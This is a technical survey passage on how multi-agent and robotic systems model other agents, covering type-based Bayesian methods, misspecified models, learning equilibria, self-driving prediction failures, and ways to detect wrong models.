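*An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested whether an agent's starting probabilities matter even if it identifies the stranger within a few rounds. The study used 78 games with two players and two actions each, which cover all the essentially different ways the players can rank the four outcomes without ties. In every match, HBA had ten types, nine generated at random and the true one. Some opponents followed a generated type for 100 rounds, while others learned from HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

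The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior:

- A uniform prior gave every type the same probability.
- A random prior put almost all the probability on a random half of the types.
- Four "value" priors favoured types that promised a good result if HBA played its best response. They measured this by HBA's payoff, the opponent's payoff, or the sum or product of the two.
- Four more priors used the same measures, but chose the probabilities to limit the expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

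HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in fewer than 20. The prior still changed its long-run payoffs with every kind of type and opponent, and many of the differences were statistically significant. This is because the prior affects the agent's first moves and the opponent reacts to them, which may permanently change the course of the match.

This can happen with an opponent that punishes for ever, and the generated types included one. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the opponent cooperates until the agent defects once, and then always defects. An agent whose prior favours an opponent that flips a coin starts by defecting. It soon identifies the real opponent, but after the 5 points from the first round it can expect at most 1 from each of the rest. Over 100 rounds that is at most 104 points, while cooperating throughout would have earned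 300. The ln N limit still holds, because it applies only to prediction errors and not to the points the agent loses through them.

Deeper planning could make the prior matter less. An agent that planned far enough ahead detected that its opening had been poor and steered the match back towards higher payoffs where it could. But planning only somewhat deeper could make the prior matter more, because a short-sighted agent may find no difference between the types within its horizon and so open the same way whatever its prior.

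The three types from the earlier example illustrate this, assuming tit-for-tat opens as though the agent had just cooperated. An agent that plans one round ahead defects under any prior, because defecting always scores more in a single round. An agent that plans two rounds ahead opens by defecting if its prior is uniform (4.8 points, against 4.5 for cooperating), but by cooperating if its prior gives tit-for-tat 80%.

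The priors also had consistent effects. The prior that favoured types against which HBA could earn a lot tended to raise HBA's own payoffs. The prior that favoured the opponent's payoff raised the opponent's earnings and the combined score. The random prior did not differ consistently from the uniform one, so concentrating probability on fewer types is not enough to explain these gains. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from optimism, because it starts by playing as if the stranger were a favourable type and quickly finds out if that is wrong. A designer could therefore compute a prior from the payoffs without estimating how common each type is. The evidence comes from small games in which the true type was always on the list.

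### Building the list from past teammates

Writing types by hand becomes difficult in complicated tasks. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) presents PLASTIC, an algorithm that can take its list of types from an expert or build it from experience with earlier teammates. One version, PLASTIC-Model, keeps a model of how each past team behaves, works out which models fit the new teammates, and uses those to plan, much as HBA does. The other, PLASTIC-Policy, learns a policy for cooperating with each past team and chooses among these policies when it meets a new one, so it doesn't have to plan during the game. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduced PLASTIC-Policy for simulated robot soccer, which is much more complex than the tasks in earlier research on ad hoc teamwork.

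Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in robot soccer. PLASTIC assumes that new teammates resemble old ones to some degree. Various developers had written the test teams independently, without designing them to be alike, yet the teams were similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. This is better evidence for lists than a test in which the list always includes the teammate's true type, although programs written for the same task may be alike because the task has few good solutions.

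The same article proposes scoring what an agent knows in advance about its teammates. The score compares the agent's predicted probabilities with the true ones, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 1, and treating every action as equally likely scores 0. A prediction worse than that scores below 0, down to −1, which means that the agent would predict better without its built-in knowledge. If the stranger in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates 95% of the time after we do, the agent's prediction of 85% scores about 0.90.

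### Hand-written rules and quickly learned predictors

Methods that learn from past teammates may need hundreds of thousands of examples. In *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023) reduce this number by having the designer write down facts about the task. Their system, KAT, learns only to predict what the other agents will do next.

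The facts are logical rules. One rule for robot soccer is that a player far from the goal can't shoot. Other rules are defaults, or soft assumptions, such as that attackers usually spread out. KAT can withdraw a default if observations contradict it. Each predictor is a small decision tree that applies a few tests to positions and recent actions to predict whether an agent will take a particular action.

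*Collaborate and Explain on the Fly*, by Dodampegama and Sridharan, describes the full cycle. At each step, KAT predicts the others' next actions, simulates their effects, selects the rules relevant to that part of the field, computes a plan, and then compares its predictions with what happened. Every predictor starts with 100 points and loses some for each wrong prediction, more for a wrong position than for a wrong orientation. KAT uses only the predictor with the most points, and learns a new one if none fits for several steps. The points work roughly like a likelihood, but KAT doesn't use them to weight the other predictors when it plans.

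The researchers tested KAT in Fort Attack, a game in which three guards defend a fort from three attackers. KAT controlled one guard and had learned its predictors from 10,000 examples of simple hand-written behaviour. When the other players also followed hand-written policies, the guards won 73% of games, compared with 63% when KAT neither revised its predictors nor switched between them. When the other players followed unfamiliar policies based on neural networks, the guards won 55% of games with KAT's full method and 47% without revising or switching. Each figure comes from 150 games, so the eight-point gap could plausibly be due to chance.

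One of the rules in Fort Attack is the assumption that a teammate who learns of a hidden attacker will shoot it. In a version where attackers could hide in a forest, KAT could tell its teammates about them. This raised the guards' win rate from 58% to 73% with one hand-written teammate policy and from 8% to 19% with another. With neural-network teammates, it made little difference under three policies, and under the fourth the rate fell from 85% to 79%. Guards under the fourth policy shot continuously anyway, so they had little use for the information.

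The comparison with data-driven methods uses Half Field Offense, a robot soccer task in which an attacking team tries to score. KAT learned from 300 games with each kind of player. PPAS, the other competing method besides PLASTIC, also uses policies learned with past teams. The table shows how often the attackers scored.

| System | 2 attackers, 2 defenders | 4 attackers, 5 defenders |
|---|---|---|
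| KAT | 79% | 30% |
| KAT's rules without predictors | 67% | 26% |
| PLASTIC | 80% | 20% |
| PPAS | 80% | 20% |

In the small game, KAT matched its rivals with far less training data. In the large game, it scored more often than its rivals, but so did its rules alone, which suggests that most of its lead came from the designer's knowledge of soccer and not from its predictions of other players. The size of the lead is uncertain because Dodampegama and Sridharan took the figures for PLASTIC and PPAS from earlier papers, and differences in set-up may have contributed to it.

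*Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) describes their later system, which does household chores with a simulated person in a simulated home. The system keeps the rules, learns its predictors from only 1,000 examples, and adds a language model, GPT-4o mini, to guess the next chore. A hand-written check then corrects the guess. The system completed its daily routines in 26.8 steps on average. Without the predictors, it needed about 10% more steps, often because it reached for the same object as the person. It needed 30% more without the guesses about future chores and 40% more without either.

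For a data-driven comparison, the researchers had the same language model choose every action. This took 50% more steps than the full system, even though they corrected the model's errors up to three times per trial. GPT-4o mini was a small model released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger models would do. The researchers also claim that writing the rules takes much less effort than training a data-driven system, but they measured only steps and time.

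### Recognising a team without seeing its actions

HBA, PLASTIC and KAT all compare predicted actions with observed ones, so they need to see or infer what their teammates do. *RecBayes*, by Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), removes this requirement. It lists known combinations of a team and a task. The agent trains a policy for each combination and records its own actions and observations during training. A neural network with a memory then learns to recognise the combination from such a record. During a game, the network supplies the probabilities that HBA would get from Bayes' rule, and the agent averages the stored policies, weighted by these probabilities.

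Averaging prepared responses takes much less computation than planning against the types, but it gives up some flexibility. If one action is second-best against every team, HBA might choose it while the team's identity is still uncertain. If each stored policy always plays its own best action, the average will never include that second-best action.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the system in level-based foraging and a game of predators chasing prey, on grids with up to 970,200 possible states. The agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around itself. The teams followed one of three strategies, and the tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach a target. The researchers compared the agent with one of the original teammates, a random player, and two agents that knew the team and task in advance and had learned with PPO and DreamerV3, standard reinforcement learning algorithms.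 They did not compare it with a rival method for ad hoc teamwork.

The network eventually identified the correct team and task in every setting. On a scale where the random player scores 0 and the original teammate scores 1, RecBayes scored above 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings with policies trained by PPO, and in 11 with policies trained by DreamerV3. Because random play is extremely slow, an agent can score high on this scale and still be much slower than the original teammate. In the larger predator game with an unknown task, the original teammate finished in 12 steps on average and the random player in 458. The two versions of RecBayes took 79 and 59 steps, for scores of 0.85 and 0.89, while the agents that knew the task took 16 to 18.

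The network identified tasks sooner than teams, but scores were lowest when the task was unknown. As in the study of priors, the harm from uncertainty depended on what the agent did before it was sure. All the teams and tasks came from the training list. The network's probabilities must add up to 1 over that list, so it would have to classify any other team as one of the listed teams.

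## What happens when the true behaviour is not on the list?

An agent that chooses among listed types predicts almost as well as one that knows the stranger's type, but only if the true type is on the list. If it isn't, the agent still applies Bayes' rule and can become almost certain of a wrong type.

### How accurate evidence can make a prediction worse

Suppose a stranger cooperates at random 65% of the time, and the designer has listed two types, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 40% of the time. Each type is wrong by 25 percentage points. The agent gives each a prior of one half, so its first prediction is their average, 65%, which happens to be right.

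Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% type by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each defection multiplies the odds in favour of the 40% type by 0.6/0.1 = 6. After 100 typical rounds, with 65 cooperations and 35 defections, the odds in favour of the 40% type are 6^35 / 2.25^65, or about 22,000 to 1. The agent now expects more defections than cooperations, although the stranger cooperates nearly twice as often as it defects.

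The Kullback-Leibler divergence determines which type the agent settles on. It is the extra log loss per round, on average, from predicting a probability q when the true probability is p:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With p = 0.65, the divergence is 0.227 for the 90% type and 0.127 for the 40% type. The 90% type fits worse because it implies that defections are rare, while the stranger defects 35% of the time. The log odds in favour of the 40% type therefore grow by about 0.1 a round, reaching 10 after 100 rounds, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. With these two types, the agent eventually settles on the 40% type for any stranger that cooperates less than about 69% of the time.

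Over 100 rounds, luck can still reverse the result, because replacing one defection with a cooperation changes the odds by a factor of 13.5.

| Cooperations in 100 rounds | Odds | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 billion to 1 for the 40% type | 40% |
| 65 | 22,000 to 1 for the 40% type | 40% |
| 69 | 1.5 to 1 for the 90% type | 70% |
| 72 | 3,700 to 1 for the 90% type | 90% |

In more than a fifth of such runs, the stranger cooperates at least 69 times. So two copies of the agent could meet the same stranger and reach opposite conclusions with great confidence.

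The agent's extra log loss is still at most ln N, but now relative to the best type on the list. With two types, the agent's total log loss is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the 40% type's. But the 40% type's log loss is 0.127 per round higher than it would be with the true probability, and this gap reaches 12.7 after 100 rounds and keeps growing.

How much this false belief reduces the agent's payoff depends on the decision it faces. Suppose it can join the stranger in a project that yields 4 if the stranger cooperates and nothing otherwise, or work alone for a guaranteed 2. Joining would earn 4 × 0.65 = 2.6 on average. An agent that believes in the 40% type expects only 1.6, so it works alone and earns 0.6 less per round on average. If working alone earned 1.5, the agent would join despite its false belief and lose nothing.

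The agent can't tell from its posterior that the true behaviour is missing from the list. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the posterior ranks the types against one another and can't measure whether any of them is true. An agent with only one type on its list would be 100% certain of that type whatever the stranger did.

### Can two learners each be on the other's list?

The problem above is easy to solve by adding a 65% type to the list. Listing the behaviour of a stranger that is also learning is harder, because what it does depends on its own list of what the agent might do.

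Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires players to give positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. This condition is stricter than it sounds. Every finite sequence of moves has positive probability under both the 90% type and the 40% type. But the stranger's long-run cooperation rate is certain to be 65%, which has probability zero under both types, so the condition fails.

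A player can meet the condition by giving the other's actual policy any positive prior probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. If all the players do this, know the game's payoffs and play best responses to their beliefs, their play of a repeated game converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy. Albrecht and colleagues extend the part of the theorem about prediction to games whose situation changes from round to round, by treating the environment as another player whose actions are those changes.

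Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For every round t, each player's list contains a policy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The list also contains the policy that never defects first. Whatever prior a player has over this list, its best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for ever. That response is on the list, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

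Adding tit-for-tat to the list means that the agent's best response is no longer on it. An agent that may be facing tit-for-tat can have reason to cooperate again after a period of mutual defection, to try to restart cooperation, and no policy on the list does that.

The difficulty goes well beyond this example. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that, in certain games and under certain conditions, players who hold beliefs about one another's behaviour cannot predict correctly while also playing optimally given those beliefs. Rock-paper-scissors gives an idea of why. If each player could predict the other's next move with certainty, each would play the move that beats it, and both would have to win the same round, which is impossible. They could predict each other's probabilities correctly if both chose each move a third of the time. But a player that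 expects this of its opponent averages zero whichever move it plays, so it has no particular reason to randomize that way itself.

Limits on computation can also keep the true behaviour off the list. Suppose an agent lists every program that chooses a move within one second. To weigh them all, it has to run them all, which takes longer than a second, so neither the agent nor a rival of the same design is on the list.

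Leike and colleagues avoid both problems with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle. An agent can ask whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it is itself more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer either way would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random and there is no contradiction.

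With this oracle, the researchers construct a class of policies that includes every policy a computer could carry out and also the best responses to a wide range of priors over the class. No computer can implement the oracle exactly. A program can produce answers that converge on the correct one, but there is no general way to know when an answer is close enough. The result therefore proves that learners can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but it does not give a designer a practical list of policies.

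The proof for Kalai and Lehrer's own setting came later. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) concluded that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution for that setting because it concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. The new paper, which Leike and Taylor co-wrote, proves that Bayesian players with beliefs over the constructed class converge to near-equilibrium play in a known repeated game.

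In an unknown game, even a grain of truth may not be enough for agents to learn to play well. Leike and colleagues consider environments where one wrong action can do permanent damage. A Bayesian agent whose prior makes an action look dangerous may never try it, and so may never discover that it was the best one. Leike and colleagues prove that agents converge to near-equilibrium play if they use Thompson sampling. In this method, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The randomness makes agents explore, but it also means they will sometimes take an action that really is dangerous. The guarantee covers only how well an agent eventually plays from the situation it has ended up in.

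### Where learners with wrong models settle

Economists have studied what happens to learners whose lists never contain the truth. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for them. The definition extends Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe. Let σ(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, Q(y | a) the true probability that it then observes y, and Q_θ(y | a) the probability according to model θ. The misfit of the model is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

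K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) Σ_y Q(y | a) ln [ Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a) ]

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, which give positive probability only to models with the smallest misfit under the policies the agents actually use. If the models include the truth and the agents' experience is enough to identify it, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Because the weights depend on the policy, an agent's own behaviour affects which wrong model fits best. Take the joint project again, with the same two types on the list, but suppose the stranger now reacts to the agent. It cooperates 95% of the time with an agent that regularly joins and 20% of the time with one that regularly works alone. Neither listed type reacts to anything. This game has at least two Berk-Nash equilibria:

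- The agent always joins and believes in the 90% type. It expects 3.6 a round and gets 3.8.
- The agent always works alone and believes in the 40% type. It expects 1.6 from joining, so it takes the certain 2.

The agent that works alone could be earning 3.8, but everything it observes fits the 40% type better than the 90% type, so more data will only strengthen its belief in the 40% type. Which equilibrium the agent reaches can depend on its prior. With equal priors, it expects 2.6 from joining and joins at once. If it initially assigns a probability of 90% to the 40% type, it expects only 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 from joining and starts by working alone, which discourages the stranger and appears to confirm the prior.

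Esponda and Pouzo prove, under fairly general conditions, that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle down, because an agent's action can make one wrong model look best, and the best response to that model can then make the other look best again. Yaw Nyarko gave an example in 1991 of a monopolist with a wrong model of demand that keeps changing its price forever.

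### When a model produces its own evidence

In the joint project, the agent's predictions were slightly wrong even about what it saw, since it expected the stranger to cooperate 90% of the time and observed 95%. An agent can also choose poorly when its predictions match everything it sees. *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (Wellman and Hu, 1998) defines a conjectural equilibrium as a state in which every agent's expectations come true and every agent responds optimally to them. In that state, an agent may still be wrong about what would happen if it took actions it never takes.

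A small market illustrates the definition. A buyer values q units of a good at 12q − q²/2, and the sellers respond to its demand so that the price per unit is q. The buyer sees this price but has to assume how it would change if the buyer bought more or less.

| The buyer's assumption | Units bought | Price per unit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its purchases don't affect the price | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| One more unit raises the price by 1 (correct) | 4 | 4 | 24 |
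| One more unit raises the price by 10 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 |

Each row is a conjectural equilibrium, because the buyer sees the price it expected and, under its own assumption, can't improve on its purchase. The buyer in the last row believes that buying a second unit would push the price to 11. It therefore never buys one, and never learns that the price would rise only to 2 and its gain would rise to 18. The buyer in the first row does much better, even though it has no model of the sellers.

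Wellman and Hu observed the same effect in simulations of agents exchanging goods. One agent learned a model of how the others would respond to it, while the rest behaved competitively. The system reliably converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended heavily on the learner's initial belief. The learner's actions tended to make its expectations come true. Depending on that initial belief, the learner ended up better or worse off than if it had not tried to model the others.

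Wellman and Hu's learner may get no evidence that it has lost anything, whereas an agent that provokes permanent punishment in the prisoner's dilemma soon sees what it has lost. To find out, Wellman and Hu's learner would have to act against its own model for a while, for example by buying an extra unit that the model predicts will leave it worse off.

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman later compared simple and elaborate assumptions in *Learning about other agents in a dynamic multiagent system* (2001). They simulated a double auction, a market in which both buyers and sellers name prices, and had agents learn models of one another, at different levels of nesting, while they traded. On average, agents that learned about the others did better than agents that ignored them. Among the learners, those with minimal assumptions tended to do better than those with overly complicated ones.

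The 2-level seller in Vidal and Durfee's market did well with nested models, but it didn't have to learn them. An agent that has to learn a nested model must assume how its rivals form expectations and how they respond to them. If the rivals do neither in the assumed way, the agent can only learn the least wrong version of the model, however much it observes. An agent that records how often its rivals name each price makes fewer assumptions. Hu and Wellman's result is evidence against choosing the most elaborate model available when nobody knows how the other agents reason, but it is a tendency in one simulated market and doesn't show that simple models are always better.

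### When a wrong list is good enough

An agent can complete its task even when its list lacks the true type, as HBA did in the foraging experiment. Albrecht and colleagues worked out conditions that guarantee this. They compare two versions of HBA on the same task. The ideal version is always given the other agents' true types, while the ordinary version has only its list and its posterior. The only goal of both is to reach a state in which the task is complete.

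Suppose the stranger alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the task is complete as soon as the agent and the stranger choose the same side in the same round. The agent's list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Each type's predictions are wrong about half the time. But both correctly predict that the stranger will go right in the second round, so the agent finishes by that round whichever type it thinks is more likely.

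Now suppose the list contains only a type that alternates starting with right. The agent goes right when the stranger goes left and left when the stranger goes right, so it never completes the task, though it always expects to. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical because it can trap the agent in a set of situations where it keeps choosing actions that it believes will complete the task, when only other actions would.

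They set out four guarantees, each stronger than the one before. The first three also require that the list is not critical.

| Guarantee for the ordinary agent | Condition that ensures it |
|---|---|
| It has some chance of finishing if the ideal agent does | It chooses only actions that could really lead to completion |
| It is certain to finish if the ideal agent is | It enters only situations that the ideal agent might also enter |
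| It is as likely to finish as the ideal agent | It chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also choose |
| It is as likely to finish within any given number of steps | Its progress matches the ideal agent's in the sense explained below |

The third guarantee is exact when the agent cares only about whether it finishes, not how soon. An agent that discounts later success may prefer a quicker action with a lower chance of success, so two agents that choose from the same set of best actions can differ in how often they finish.

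The condition for the fourth guarantee is a probabilistic bisimulation, a concept from the mathematics of checking computer programs. Two processes satisfy it if the situations can be sorted into groups that meet three requirements. Both processes start in the same group. No group contains both completed and unfinished situations. From any situation in a group, both processes have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups.

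Suppose two robots have to move a red box and a blue box of the same weight. One robot wrongly expects its partner to take the red box, but loses no time adjusting when the partner takes the blue one. The robots therefore finish as quickly as if the prediction had been right. "Red box moved" and "blue box moved" can belong to the same group, because the same amount of work remains in both situations. If the blue box were heavier, the two situations might have to go into different groups, and the guarantee could fail.

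Existing algorithms can check for a bisimulation automatically, but they require the true types as input as well as the listed ones. If the designer knew the true types, the agent could use those instead of the list. A designer can only test the list in advance against behaviours that somebody has thought of. The analysis also gives a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 for everything else, so it ignores any damage done along the way.

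### Wrong assumptions on the road

Self-driving cars have to predict what other road users will do, and official and company reports describe several collisions in which those predictions failed. On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, when it found sandbags around a storm drain blocking its path. It stopped, then moved back towards the centre of the lane at less than 2 miles an hour and struck the side of a bus approaching from behind at about 15. Google wrote in its monthly report for February 2016 that the car had predicted the bus would yield. The test driver had reasonably expected the same. Google changed the software so that its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the terms used here, it revised the probabilities attached to one type of road user.

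On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and predicted her path from the current label. It predicted that a bicycle would continue along its lane, and it assigned no destination to an unknown object.

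Each time the label changed, the system also discarded its record of where she had been, which would have shown her steadily crossing the road. It therefore lacked both the right hypothesis and the evidence against the wrong ones. The crash had other causes too. The board attributed it chiefly to the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The system also waited for a second after recognising the emergency, a delay that Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms.

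A built-in assumption can cause every vehicle in a fleet to make the same error. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it said the cars had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Both cars used the same model, whereas two human drivers might have made different predictions.

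Google's car wrongly predicted that another driver would give way, but designers can't avoid such errors simply by assuming that nobody will yield. In April 2025, an empty robotaxi built by Amazon's Zoox was driving in Las Vegas when a car approached from a driveway. The robotaxi predicted that the car would pull forward, so it slowed and steered to the right. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid hitting it. The following month Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles because, according to the US road safety regulator's recall notice, it could inaccurately predict the movement of another car.

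## How can an agent detect a wrong model and limit the damage?

An agent's posterior only ranks the types on its list, so to find out whether they are all wrong, the agent has to compare each type's predictions with what the other agent did. Albrecht and colleagues note that earlier AI research on types had not considered how to detect wrong ones.

In the earlier example, the stranger cooperates 65% of the time, but the agent lists only a 90% type and a 40% type. After 100 typical rounds, the agent is almost certain that the stranger is the 40% type. But that type would cooperate about 40 times, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the agent saw 65 cooperations, which is about five standard deviations too many. For the 90% type, 65 is more than eight standard deviations too few. The agent can therefore reject both types.

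### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Counting cooperations works here because each type predicts the same probability in every round. Most types change their predictions during the game, and *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a test that handles such types. In the paper's example, one agent observes another that has three possible actions. The last column shows one of several scores the test uses. It is the probability the hypothesis gave to the action taken, divided by the highest probability it gave to any action in that round.

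| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. If the hypothesis were correct, we would expect an average of 0.81, and only about one run in 300 would score 0.47 or lower. We can calculate this by going through all 243 possible sequences of actions. Longer games have far too many sequences for that, so the algorithm estimates the distribution of scores while the game is running:

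1. After each round, it adds one action to each of N artificial sequences, drawing the action from the hypothesis. In most of the tests, N was 50.
2. It computes a test statistic for the real sequence and for every artificial one.
3. It fits a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the artificial results.
4. It divides the height of the curve at the real result by the height of its peak, and rejects the hypothesis if this ratio is below 0.01.

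The test statistic for a sequence x after t rounds is

T(x) = (1/t) Σ_τ [ z(x₁ … x_τ) − z(â₁ … â_τ) ]

Here z is the score of the first τ actions, and â is one further sequence drawn from the hypothesis, used as a common reference. If the designer supplies several scores, the algorithm averages the differences. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the statistic eventually follows an ordinary bell curve, but its distribution can be lopsided early in a game, so they use a curve that allows for asymmetry. Their threshold is stricter than it looks, because the height of a symmetrical bell curve drops to 1% of the peak at about three standard deviations, and a correct hypothesis would produce a result that extreme only about 0.2% of the time.

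In 1,000 simulated games of 10,000 rounds each, half with a correct hypothesis, the algorithm often made the right decision in nearly 100% of rounds. The opponents in these games followed random sequences of probabilities and did not react to anything. A score that compared only the overall frequencies of actions was very bad at detecting wrong hypotheses, because the frequencies of all such opponents even out in the long run. These accuracies are averages over rounds, and an agent that repeats the test every round has thousands of chances to reject a correct hypothesis through bad luck, so it shouldn't abandon a model after one rejection. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest changing plans if the test rejects a hypothesis persistently.

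With opponents that adapted to the agent, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. The test can only use situations that the agent's own behaviour brings about. Suppose the agent always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and believes that its opponent always cooperates too. If the opponent would punish a single defection for ever, nothing the agent sees will contradict its belief. When the testing agent acted at random, it detected many more of the wrong hypotheses. But acting at random means sometimes defecting, and a single defection would end this opponent's cooperation for good.

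Detection also takes time, especially when the error is small. With a simple count and a 1% threshold, the agent would typically need about 25 rounds to reject the 40% type and about 640 to reject a 60% type. In the joint project described earlier, the agent loses 0.6 points a round by believing in the 40% type, or about 15 points before it rejects that type. It would lose nothing by believing in the 60% type, because it would join the project anyway. So the errors that take longest to detect may be harmless, but this depends on the decision.

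### Widening predictions when the model fits badly

A robot near people can't wait 25 rounds. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a robot infer continuously how well its model of a person fits and adjust the spread of its predictions. Their example is a small quadcopter that flies through a room where somebody is walking. The robot assumes that the person is heading for a known goal, and that better steps are exponentially more likely:

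P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ_u′ e^(βQ(u′))

Here u is a step, and Q(u) is minus the total distance the person will walk to the goal if they start with that step. Researchers usually read β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. A person who walks around a puddle is rational, but a robot that can't see the puddle should stop trusting its predictions.

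Suppose the goal is five metres straight ahead, and the person can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. The robot considers two values of β and gives each a probability of one half.

| Step | Total distance | Probability if β = 0.05 | Probability if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 5.0 m | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Left | 6.1 m | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Right | 6.1 m | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Back | 7.0 m | 0.24 | 0.01 |

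The person steps left. This is 2.8 times as likely under the low β as under the high one, so the probability of the low β rises from 50% to 74%. The robot's estimated probability that the next step will be forward falls from 53% to 40%. The real system uses about ten values of β. Between observations it also makes their probabilities slightly more equal, so old evidence fades and the robot can regain confidence.

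A low β works much like a coin-flipper on a list of types. Both give every action a similar probability, so no behaviour counts heavily against them. If the designer had added a coin-flipper to the 90% and 40% types, the agent would have settled on it. The agent would still have been wrong about the stranger, but its extra log loss per round would have fallen from 0.127 to 0.046.

The robot's planner rejects any position where the predicted probability of a collision is above 1%. To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared it with robots whose β stayed at 0.05 or at 10:

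- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three robots performed about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while both of the others came closer. It also reached its own goal sooner.
- When people walked to two known goals and then an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, and the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

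Vague predictions don't automatically make a robot cautious. Surprisingly, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people at the spill, perhaps because its predictions spread the probability so thinly across the floor that even places near the person fell below the 1% limit.

The evidence is limited because the recorded people couldn't react to the robot. The two fixed values of β were also extremes, so a moderate one might have done better. The planner underestimates the risk of a whole path because it counts only the most dangerous moment, though the robot keeps replanning as it flies. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the inference.

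### Limiting trust in competitive games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that doubts its model can fall back on equilibrium play or rely on the model only part of the time. Suppose the designer believes that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50% of the time and the other two moves 25% each. Paper then earns 0.25 points a round on average, but an opponent that expects paper will play scissors and win a point every round. The agent can instead play paper 20% of the time and follow the equilibrium policy otherwise. This earns 0.05 points a round on average if the belief is right and loses at most 0.2 if it is wrong.

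To earn more for the same risk, the agent can use the ε-safe strategies proposed in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004). The worst-case payoff of an ε-safe strategy is at most ε below the value the agent can guarantee itself. The agent chooses ε, then looks for the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average if the belief is right | Worst average |
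|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Simple compromise | 4/15 | 7/15 | 4/15 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
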